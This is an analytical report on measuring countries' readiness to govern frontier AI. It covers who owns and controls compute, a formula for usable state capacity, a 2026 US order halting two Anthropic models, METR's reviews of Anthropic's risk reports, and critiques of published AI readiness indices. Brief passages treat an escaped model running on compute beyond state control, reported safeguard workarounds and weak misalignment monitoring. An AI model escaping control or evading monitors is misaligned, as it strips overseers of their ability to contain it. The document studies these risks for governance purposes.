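The Productive Capacities Index from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development agency, rates a whole economy in eight categories, including energy, transport, natural capital, institutions and human capital. A designer who used it as a productive pillar would count institutions and human capital twice. UNCTAD's Frontier Technologies Readiness Index rates countries on digital infrastructure, skills, research, industry and access to finance. Its "frontier" technologies are new technologies in general, such as solar power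 and gene editing as well as AI. Both indices describe how well an economy could make or adopt things, but neither measures how many AI chips a country has or who owns them.

Energy is the newest item on these lists. It has some advantages as an indicator because the power supply of a very large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power. That capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. But electricity is an imperfect measure of compute, because newer chips do more computation with the same power.

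### More compute means more to govern

All these tools give compute a positive sign, so that more is better. For a readiness score this is only half right.

Compute helps a state prepare to govern frontier AI. Public testers need chips to run a model thousands of times in search of dangerous behaviour, and a state whose law covers many data centres has leverage over the companies that need them. But compute also creates much of the work of governing AI, because it lets more companies train frontier models and gives an escaped model more places to run.

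Suppose that companies in a country own 50 units of compute and a public testing laboratory owns 5. If the companies double their compute to 100 units in a year and the laboratory adds none, the country's productive score nearly doubles, from 55 to 105, on an index that counts all of this compute. But the government has fallen further behind the companies, because its laboratory now has a twentieth as much compute as they do, down from a tenth.

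It would be better to use compute twice, counting the part that the government can use as readiness and reporting the whole stock separately as exposure. Giving compute a negative weight would reward a country for closing its public laboratory and would rank countries with no compute highest. Leaving compute out would hide differences in what governments can do.

Jason Hung, a sociologist, has proposed measuring the gap between a country's compute and its AI safety laws. The proposal is at an early stage and has no published formula, but its simplest form would subtract a country's safety law score from its compute score. The host country and the importer imagined earlier had equal totals. If their institutional scores stood for safety law and their productive scores for compute, the host's gap would be 55 points (90 − 35) and the importer's would be −60 (20 − 80). The gap therefore identifies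 the country whose companies are ahead of its laws, which the total could not do.

The gap would be misleading as a ranking, though. A country with no compute and no safety law has a gap of zero, and so does a country that scores 90 on both. The subtraction treats a point of law as equal to a point of compute, which is the kind of exchange rate that Ravallion objected to. It also counts every chip as a burden, including those in the government's own laboratory. A country could close its gap by pushing data centres abroad, where the same companies would train the same models. Hung's gap would work better as a warning beside a readiness score than as a replacement for one.

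### Who owns the compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI, classed large AI clusters as private if companies owned them and public if government bodies or universities did. It classed clusters as mixed if they had both kinds of owner, or if they were private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The private share of total performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The shift may have been larger than these figures show, because companies are less likely than public owners to publish details of their machines.

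More recent data count chips instead of clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Google alone has roughly a quarter. These estimates show how concentrated private ownership has become, but they do not provide a newer figure for the public share because they group owners by company, not by sector.

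The figures for China depend heavily on the measure. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The 15 per cent given earlier is Epoch AI's figure for large clusters located in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the ownership data but measures electricity, and arrives at about 11 per cent, probably because Chinese companies' chips need more power for the same work. The 5 per cent figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. An indicator designer could cite a respectable source for any of the three figures.

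The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts the AI supercomputers that governments own or share with companies. China has 85, Europe and Central Asia 44 (up from 3 in 2018), North America 41, and the Middle East and North Africa 3. The counts are not adjusted for size, so a modest university cluster counts the same as a huge national one.

The US federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, about fourteen times as much.

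Companies that train AI models often do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. With Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, the total for five developers was about 6.1 million, or roughly a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. A regulator who wanted to stop a training run might therefore have to deal with both the developer and the owner of the chips, possibly in different countries.

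### Location, owner, supplier and control

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. Its evidence covers nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70 per cent of the global market.

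Most countries score zero even at the first level. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are groups of large linked data centres. Only 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the hardware to train AI.

A readiness score also has to capture a fourth level, which is whose orders the people running the machines will follow. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring it. The paper uses public reports on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value, and 56 per cent of the value of projects reported to involve AI. No operator could be identified for 36 per cent of the total value, so American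 companies had three quarters of the value whose operator was known.

Under international law, the country where such a data centre stands can regulate it (the territorial principle), and so can the home country of the company that runs it (the nationality principle). Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends not only on a legal claim but also on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. They also note that earlier maps of compute often treated a data centre's location as proof that the host country controlled it. An index that adds up compute by territory makes the same assumption.

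| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large AI clusters? (share of performance, May 2025) | About 75% | 15% |
| Who owns the AI chips? (share of computing power, end of 2025) | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Who supplies the AI chips? (share of computing power) | Over 60% for Nvidia alone | A small but growing share, from Huawei |
| Who operates data centres outside the United States? (share of investment value, to 2024) | 48% | 5% |

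The United States leads in every row, so the choice of measure would hardly change its rank, but the choice matters more for other countries. Taiwan, where the chip manufacturer TSMC is based, would rank much higher on a measure of supply. A country with many American-run data centres would rank higher by location than by ownership. The last row is the least certain, because its data stop in 2024, include projects that might never open, and use investment as a stand-in for compute.

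### A formula for usable capacity

A designer can make the problem of control explicit by writing usable capacity as

*U* = *G* + *s* × *P*,

where *G* is the AI capital that the state owns, *P* is the capital that companies own, and *s* is the share of *P* that the government could use or direct when it needed to. If *s* is 0, private capital adds nothing to readiness. If *s* is 1, the state can use it as freely as its own.

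A hypothetical country X has 5 public units of compute and 95 private ones, while country Y has 20 public units and no private ones. Counting compute by location gives X 100 units and Y 20. If X's government can use a share *s* of the private units, its usable capacity is 5 + 95*s*, which is more than Y's 20 only if *s* is above 15/95, or about 0.16. If the government can use a tenth of them, X has 14.5 usable units and ranks behind Y, despite having five times as much compute on its territory.

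*s* is hard to estimate. If a careful expert put it between 0.05 and 0.3, X could have anywhere from 9.75 to 33.5 usable units, and the data would not show which country was ahead. An index that leaves *s* out avoids this uncertainty only by assuming that *s* is exactly 1.

*s* also depends on what the government wants to do. The shares in this table are invented, but their order is realistic for a country with strong law and a small testing agency.

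| Purpose | Assumed *s* in X | X's usable units | Y's usable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 0.01 | 6 | 20 |
| Halting models | 0.90 | 90.5 | 20 |
| Using compute in an emergency, within a week | 0.10 | 14.5 | 20 |

Testing takes chips and access to the model. Anyone with enough money can rent chips. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, the American testing centre's whole $10 million annual allocation would pay for about 570 of them for a year. OpenAI has 1.7 million, but testers need far fewer chips than developers do. But a testing centre can't get access to an unreleased model, whatever its budget, if the developer refuses and the law allows that.

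To halt a model, a government needs to issue an order that somebody is obliged to obey. It doesn't need chips of its own, and concentrated ownership helps because a handful of companies could carry out the order. The share of copies that an order could halt falls towards zero for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

A score for halting, however, should be based on the capacity beyond a country's control, (1 − *s*) × *P*. Country X can shut down 90.5 units, but the 9.5 it cannot shut down equal nearly half of Y's entire stock. Y can shut down everything it has. An escaped model needs only a small part of those 9.5 units to keep running, so X is worse placed to contain it even though its usable capacity is more than four times Y's.

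Using private compute in an emergency, perhaps to search millions of systems for a flaw that an AI has started exploiting, probably falls between the two. The companies' chips are already busy, some with work for hospitals and banks, so the government would have to decide whose service to interrupt. It would also need a contract or legal power to take over capacity, and engineers to move its work onto unfamiliar machines. Because these steps take time, a government might obtain almost nothing on the first day and a good deal after a month. Any estimate of *s* should therefore state how soon the capacity is needed.

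### Whether private capital counts as state capacity

The case for setting *s* close to zero is that owners use private capital for their own ends. Companies commit their compute to customers by contract, and they can challenge a government order in court or build their next data centre elsewhere. A government may also depend on these companies for its own software and so be reluctant to confront them. On this view, a country that hosts a frontier developer gains a powerful interest group, and the developer's assets should not count towards the state's readiness.

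However, states routinely direct things they do not own. A government that owns no airliners can ground every aircraft of a given type. It can also license data centres and chip exports, tax AI companies to pay for inspectors, and require safety tests in its purchasing contracts. Some states can compel supply. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to prioritise government orders. Stanford HAI adds that the line between public and private compute has blurred, because governments can use many private clusters through commercial cloud services.

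In June 2026 a US government order led to the shutdown of two privately owned frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order required their developer, Anthropic, to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic chose not to sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality. It switched both models off worldwide on 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal*.

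The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that an activity needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chips, but an order this broad had no precedent.

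The episode is strong evidence that *s* can be close to 1 for halting a closed model in the country where its developer is based, though it is much weaker evidence of readiness. The order was about foreigners, but American customers lost access too. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a reported way around the models' safeguards. The company considered the problem minor and common to other models. Outsiders can't judge who was right because the evidence is secret. A government that can stop any model but has little ability to tell which ones are dangerous would score very well on halting, even though it might stop the wrong one.

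Ownership of AI capital is therefore a poor guide to a government's power over it, because a determined government can forbid more than ownership suggests but can examine or use less.

### Four positions

Country comparisons need one more refinement, because some private capital on a country's territory belongs to foreign companies, and some of its own companies' capital is abroad. The formula becomes

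*U* = *G* + *s*₁*D* + *s*₂*F* + *s*₃*A*,

where *D* is capital at home that belongs to domestic companies, *F* is capital at home that belongs to foreign ones, and *A* is what domestic companies own abroad. The government's power is usually greatest over *D*.

**The United States** has large amounts of *D* and *A*. Its companies own most of the world's AI chips and operate about half, by value, of the data centres abroad in Richardson and colleagues' sample. Counting compute by territory therefore understates how much of it a US government order could reach. Used as a measure of the country's ability to test models, the same count would be a large overstatement, because testing relies on a small centre and on developers' cooperation.

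**China** has more state-backed AI supercomputers than any region in the Stanford count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its "China" category covers companies based in the country and does not mean that the government owns the chips. The state may still have a high *s*, since Chinese law, like American law, can require companies to hand over data wherever they store it. China's weak point is its chip supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also reports that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which a foreign government could cut off. An index would need to combine a high *s* with a very uncertain *P*.

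The labels "public" and "private" can mislead in a Gulf state with state-linked companies. If a royal family's investment fund controls the national AI company, a researcher could reasonably label the company's data centre private because a company owns it, although the ruler could easily redirect it. Here *s* for domestic capital would be close to 1. The state would have less control if the centre depended on an American partner. Stanford HAI lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries with partnerships under Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. If an American company ran such a site, the host state could order its own firm to stop work, but it could not make the American partner run a model that the US government had forbidden it to export.

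**A country that hosts foreign-owned data centres** has a large *F* and little else. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries where American companies were the only operators to which they could attribute investment. Such a country can refuse planning permission, send inspectors or cut off the electricity, so it can halt a whole site, along with every other service that runs there. It usually can't see what customers are computing, and its officials have no more access to a foreign developer's model than any other customer. If it has 2 public units, 60 foreign-owned units and an *s*₂ of 0.05 for testing, its usable capacity is 5 units, although 62 are located there. It can also lose access to foreign models suddenly. Under the June order, any foreign government that relied on those two models for its own defence would have lost them the same day.

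Host countries can try to raise *s*₂. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with different requirements for European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is (Tech Policy Press, *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*). American companies also sell "sovereign" products to governments that want more control. Stanford HAI surveyed offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers without ending that dependence. A designer should therefore check who has the right to suspend the service before counting such a purchase as the country's own capacity.

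### Knowledge that companies hold

Private AI capital also includes what a company knows about its models. Governments need that knowledge to decide whether to use their powers, but indices of data centres or investment do not measure it.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has checked several of these reports against non-public material. METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 report's section on the danger of AI automating its own research and development and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

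METR assessed a later report in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

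A ministry that read only the public report would have reached the right conclusion about July, but partly for the wrong reasons. It would have had too much confidence in the monitoring, which matters more as models become more capable. The country would still get full marks on an indicator of whether developers publish risk reports, and such publications can raise a country's tier. A count of released models would also have missed Anthropic's most capable model on the report's cut-off date, because Anthropic was using it only internally.

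From August to October 2026, METR's staff had much deeper access to Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up AI research. If the effect became large, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. Anthropic could black out any non-public information in the result, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's summary of the redactions, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

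Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers, which is a serious concern if the aim is to avoid speeding up a race. But this is a much weaker reason to withhold the information from officials bound by secrecy than from the public. Bank supervisors, for example, already read confidential accounts that competitors never see.

Unlike a bank supervisor, METR had access only because Anthropic offered it, and the company could decline to do so again. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but objected that six people could not audit a frontier developer. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. Others quoted in the article were more enthusiastic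 and hoped the practice would become standard across the industry.

The usable-capacity formula also applies to knowledge, with *s* as the share of a company's safety evidence that officials could obtain by right. A designer could estimate *s* by asking whether a named agency may inspect unreleased models, read internal incident logs and see unredacted outside reviews, and whether it has ever done so. The reporting laws in California and New York give officials some of this evidence, but mostly after something has gone wrong. Most countries have no frontier developer under their law, so their *s* would be close to zero unless the developer's host government agreed to share what it learned.

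## Published weighted indices of AI readiness and governance

Most published indices rate how well a country can use AI, and only a few rate how well it can govern AI. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classifies the indices of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Oxford Insights under development and adoption, and the Global Index on Responsible AI under governance and responsibility. Of the five indices in the table, only the Global Index for AI Safety is mainly about the dangers of AI.

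| Index | What its makers set out to measure | Countries | Structure | Part closest to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | Readiness to adopt and integrate AI | 174 | 4 pillars | Regulation and ethics |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | 195 | 6 pillars, 69 indicators | Resilience |
| OECD.AI Index | How far countries have carried out the OECD's Recommendation on AI | OECD members | 5 policy areas, 28 indicators | International cooperation |
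| AGILE Index 2025 | Whether AI governance matches AI development | 40 | 4 pillars, 43 indicators | Governance instruments |
| Global Index for AI Safety | Readiness for AI safety challenges | 40 | 6 pillars, 12 dimensions | Most of it |

### Three indices of AI adoption and policy

The IMF's index uses data from 2023. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon 2025), a World Bank working paper, describes its four equally weighted pillars: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Singapore came first. According to figures compiled by Levy Yeyati, the United States was third with 77 out of 100, the United Kingdom twelfth with 73 and China 29th with 64.

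Very little of that score concerns frontier risk. The regulation pillar covers general features of a country's legal system, such as how easily its laws adapt. In the integration pillar, countries lose points for tariffs, other trade barriers and limits on the movement of capital and workers. Mandon thinks this may understate China's strength in innovation. A government that restricts chip exports to slow a dangerous AI programme could also lose points, because the restriction is a trade barrier.

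Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition of its Government AI Readiness Index in December 2025 and replaced it with a corrected version in January 2026. The corrected version was still the latest in early December 2026. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) define an AI-ready government as one that can harness AI to benefit the public. The United States leads with 88.36 out of 100, followed by France with 80.81 and the United Kingdom with 77.75. The Netherlands, South Korea, Germany, Singapore, China, Australia and Norway complete the top ten.

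The six pillars have unequal weights. The published totals of the three leaders and ten other countries match, to within a hundredth of a point, weights of 25 per cent each for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15 per cent each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10 per cent each for policy capacity and resilience. Half of the score therefore depends on a country's computing, data, AI industry and skills. With equal weights, China would fall from eighth to twelfth and Denmark would rise from eleventh to fifth.

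The index covers frontier risk mainly in its resilience pillar, which assesses how a government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of AI and new threats to national security. Even if half of that pillar concerned dangerous AI systems, the subject would account for only 5 per cent of the total score. Denmark ranks first on resilience, the United States ninth and Kenya 18th, ahead of Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Kenya's rank may have benefited from its membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which no other country in Sub-Saharan Africa belongs. Membership gives a government useful contacts but is not evidence that it could contain an escaped model.

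The OECD introduced the OECD.AI Index in a technical paper in 2026. The index covers the policies that the OECD's Recommendation on AI asks governments to adopt, which concern research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. The Recommendation's principle on robustness, security and safety is in a separate part addressed to those who build and use AI, so the index probably contains little on dangerous models. It also excludes non-OECD countries, including China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

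### What a policy score of 88 rewards

Kazakhstan scores higher than Germany on policy capacity in the Oxford index, and more than twice as high as Switzerland.

| Pillar | Weight | Germany | Switzerland | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 84.5 | 39.0 | **88.0** |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | **73.3** | 69.0 | 53.9 |
| Governance | 15% | **91.2** | 89.2 | 64.6 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | **82.9** | 73.9 | 73.6 |
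| Development and diffusion | 25% | **66.2** | 61.4 | 39.9 |
| Resilience | 10% | **73.4** | 59.8 | 37.4 |
| Total | | 76.8 | 66.9 | 56.7 |
| Rank | | 6th | 26th | 58th |

Iida and colleagues describe policy capacity as the ability to design and carry out AI policies that fit a clear national vision. A government shows commitment by assigning resources to that vision and cooperating with other countries. Kazakhstan has done a good deal in both areas. Mandon describes its national AI development plan for 2024 to 2029, and The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* (2026) reports that the government pledged in 2025 to train a million citizens in AI skills.

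The scores appear to come from a checklist, because very different countries have exactly the same score. Germany, Iran and the Philippines each score 84.5, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Norway and Thailand each score 88, and Switzerland and Libya each score 39. Such ties are common when a score adds up a few answers of "yes" or "partly", and would be rare if assessors graded how well each government makes policy. According to iAfrica's *Egypt Tops Africa in Oxford Insights’ 2025 Government AI Readiness Index*, Egypt has a perfect 100, as do Australia, Serbia and the United Kingdom.

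Türkiye scores 77 for policy capacity, although the Oxford report found that it had not fulfilled some commitments from its earlier strategy, according to The Astana Times. This suggests that the pillar gives more credit for adopting a plan than for completing it.

The pillar that counts plans is a poor guide to risk governance. Switzerland gets a low mark on it but scores far above Kazakhstan on governance and resilience, the two pillars where a regulator or an emergency plan would be most likely to affect the score. There is still a case for counting plans, because a government that has named a responsible ministry and set aside money is probably better placed to act than one that has done neither, and Switzerland's low mark may reflect a real gap.

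The policy score's low weight limits how much it distorts the rankings. If nothing else changed, Switzerland would rise from 26th to 16th with Germany's policy score, and Kazakhstan would fall from 58th to 69th with Switzerland's. A government can still quickly gain about ten places through documents and commitments, which are much cheaper than data centres.

### New method, new ranks

The Tashkent Times reports that the 2024 edition of the Oxford index covered 188 countries with 40 indicators in three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. That edition measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition has a broader focus, with 69 indicators in six pillars.

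The United States was first in both editions. The United Kingdom rose from fifth to third, China from 23rd to eighth and Spain from 31st to 13th. Lower down, Azerbaijan climbed more than 40 places. The United Kingdom's 2024 rank comes from Levy Yeyati, who labels the data as 2023, but China's rank of 23rd shows that they are from the 2024 edition.

| Country | 2024 edition | 2025 edition, as first published | 2025 edition, corrected |
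|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23rd | 6th | 8th |
| Philippines | 56th | 49th | 43rd |
| Egypt | 65th | 51st | 52nd |
| Kazakhstan | 76th | 60th | 58th |
| Azerbaijan | 111th | 70th | 69th |

Azerbaijan may have made a lot of progress on AI in a year, but comparing its 2024 and 2025 ranks cannot show this because the method changed. Separating progress from the change in method would require recalculating one year's scores with the other year's indicators and weights. The same problem applies to China's rise, which Iida and colleagues attribute to growing evidence of its capabilities. They add that fuller information would probably place China higher still. They may well be right, but the new formula could have changed China's rank even if the evidence had stayed the same.

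Governments and newspapers mostly treated the new ranks as progress. The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness* says that Kazakhstan's AI ministry highlighted the country's rise of 16 places to 60th, which the article calls a significant improvement.

The later correction changed countries' ranks, although the method stayed the same. The January report states that the December version contained incorrect scores and rankings. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) had reported South Korea in eighth place and Taiwan in 26th, but the corrected table has them fifth and 31st. *Türkiye strengthens global AI readiness ranking* (Shiraliyeva, 2026) still gave Türkiye's old rank on 17 January.

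The correction raised Türkiye's score from 58.10 to 58.91, but its rank fell from 48th to 53rd because other countries gained more. China's total also rose, from 75.55 to about 76.3, but it dropped two places. The weights that match the January totals also reproduce Türkiye's old total, so the errors were in the data below the pillars, not in the final formula.

Small errors matter because the countries' scores are so close together. In the corrected table, the six countries ranked third to eighth are within 1.5 points of each other, and the correction changed the Philippines' score by almost twice that. Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) also published a second version of *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* two weeks after the first, with what they describe as minor corrections. Treating the countries ranked third to eighth as tied would lose little information.

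### Two indices from Beijing

A team led by Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, produces two indices that are more directly about governing AI. Both cover 40 countries, but a different country ranks first in each.

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores countries on AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness, using data up to 2024. It sorts them into three tiers, divided at scores of 60 and 50. China scored highest at 70.1, followed by the United States at 69.9. The United Kingdom scored 67.6.

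The AGILE Index's guiding principle is that a country's level of AI governance should match its level of AI development. A total score cannot show whether they match, so the index's second way of presenting the results is more useful here. It sorts countries into four types by the pattern of their pillar scores. One type, "Governance Shortfallers", includes Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, whose AI development is ahead of their governance instruments.

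Some indicators reward things that have little to do with readiness or may reduce it. Public awareness of AI, trust in it and optimism about it raise the effectiveness score, so a sceptical public that wanted stricter testing would lower it. The same pillar covers the openness of a country's AI models, which helps independent researchers but makes the models harder for a government to halt. Countries with fewer AI incidents tend to do better on the environment pillar, so lower exposure to AI counts as better governance.

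The United States was ahead of China in the 2024 edition, which covered 14 countries. The team attributes the reversal mainly to the repeal of Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order on safe AI, and to a more lenient American approach to legislation. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, so some loss of points was reasonable. But a gap of 0.2 points is too small to show that China governs AI better. Chinese public funds paid for the research, which is another reason for caution, although the team's other index, published five months earlier, put China third.

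The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) comes closest of the five indices to measuring readiness for frontier risk. It was published in February 2025 and has six pillars: the governance environment, national safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks, research, international participation, and "existential safety preemption", meaning planning against AI that could threaten human survival. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6, China with 72.7, South Korea with 70.3 and Japan with 66.6. The Netherlands came twelfth with 40.2 and the next country scored 27.9. The 28 countries below the Netherlands are within about 12 points of each other.

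Government planning makes up 60 per cent of the existential safety pillar, and the team gave every country zero for it because it found no such plans anywhere. The other 40 per cent comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave companies in 2024 for their existential safety strategies. Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and OpenAI a D−, while xAI, Meta and China's Zhipu AI each got an F. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and China had a company on the list. If the six pillars have equal weights, government planning is worth 10 points out of 100 in the overall index.

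The index gives every government a zero, which is informative about the world but does not distinguish between countries. Differences in their existential safety scores therefore come entirely from what private firms inside their borders have written. The index also seems to assign firms to countries inconsistently. It credits the United Kingdom with Google DeepMind's grade, although the company has an American parent. But it gives the United Kingdom no credit for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in 2024, presumably because Google signed as an American company.

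For the institutions pillar, the team counted nine countries with a national AI safety institution, including Argentina. That label is misleading for Argentina's body, a unit in the security ministry that uses AI to fight crime. It does not test AI models for danger, so it belongs in a different category from the British or Japanese institutes. Argentina has the highest score of the 28 countries below the gap.

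The laws pillar also has a problem with how it scores European Union members. The team reports that 17 of the 40 countries had laws, policies or technical frameworks on AI safety. The sample includes 13 EU members, and eight countries outside the EU had both a law and a framework. If the team had credited the EU's AI Act to every member, the count would have been at least 21, so some members must have received no credit for it.

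This probably helps explain Denmark's low score of 19.1, which ranks 37th of 40, below Russia and Thailand. In the Oxford index, Denmark has the highest resilience score of all 195 countries. The two indices measure different things, so either result could be cited in good faith.

The Global Index for AI Safety is also well out of date. Its score depends heavily on new laws and agencies, but its institutional data stop in early 2025, almost two years ago. Since then, California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, and the American safety institute has changed its name and role.

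### How far the indices agree

Levy Yeyati measured how closely the indices agree by correlating the scores of each pair for the countries that both covered. The average correlation was 0.47 across five indices and fell to 0.33 with the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI included.

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| IMF and Oxford Insights | 0.93 |
| Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | 0.88 |
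| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | 0.32 |
| Tortoise Media and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | −0.44 |

Indices that measure different things can correlate weakly without either being wrong. For example, Tortoise Media, a British news company, ranks national AI industries, while the OECD's toolkit covers the use of digital technology in general. Levy Yeyati compares some of the correlations to flipping a coin, which is fair for the correlation of 0.05 but not for the average of 0.47.

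Correlations between indices also depend on which countries they cover. The IMF and Oxford indices both include very rich and very poor countries, and almost any two measures of development will rank Norway above Niger. The AGILE Index covers only 40 countries, most of them fairly prosperous, so its ranking depends on smaller differences. In Mandon's results, the IMF index had a correlation of 0.84 with a measure of economic sophistication across 125 countries, but 0.67 across the 69 middle-income countries alone. A correlation of 0.93 among more than 170 countries is therefore not directly comparable with one of 0.50 among 40, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges.

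Ranks need the same caution. India ranked fourth of 36 countries on Stanford's tool, 34th of 40 on the AGILE Index and 65th of 174 on the IMF index. Each step is a gap of about 30 places, but the disagreement between Stanford and AGILE is much more serious than the one between AGILE and the IMF, because the IMF ranked far more countries.

For governance readiness, the parts of each index that deal with rules and institutions matter more than the totals. Levy Yeyati also compared these.

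| Governance component | Correlation with Oxford's governance component | Correlation with the IMF's regulation pillar |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, regulation and ethics | 0.85 | – |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, government frameworks | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| AGILE, governance instruments | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| AGILE, governance effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| AGILE, governance environment | 0.02 | −0.15 |

The AGILE components hardly agree with the others. The smaller sample explains some of this, but the components probably also measure different things. AGILE's instruments pillar covers AI strategies, AI legislation and participation in international AI bodies. The IMF's regulation pillar covers the legal system as a whole, and a country can have excellent courts and few rules on AI. Averaging the two would hide the difference between a country's general legal system and its AI-specific governance,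 which a government would need to see to decide what to fix.

The corrected Oxford index and the Global Index for AI Safety agree more closely on the highest-ranked countries. Eight countries are in the top ten of both: Australia, China, France, Germany, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Outside this group, Norway is tenth in one index and 28th in the other, and Spain is 13th and 25th. The indices therefore agree about which countries have large AI sectors or active safety institutes, and they are least reliable for the many countries that have neither.

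### Readiness and national wealth

Economic development explains much of what the adoption indices measure. Mandon compared the IMF scores of 125 countries with their economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated an economy is, using data on exports and published research from 2021 and 2022. Complexity accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in IMF scores, a correlation of 0.89. Among 43 low-income and lower-middle-income countries, the population-weighted correlation was 0.83.

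Some of the link between the IMF index and economic complexity exists because the two overlap in what they measure. The IMF index includes research spending and openness to trade, and complexity also reflects research and exports. But the link with long-run development also appears in other data. Mandon tested 67 historical, political and economic variables and found that life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the best predictors of the 2023 score. Frequent revolutions and coups went with lower scores. Because conditions in 1960 predict the score so well, government action on AI in the 2020s can have had only a modest effect on it.

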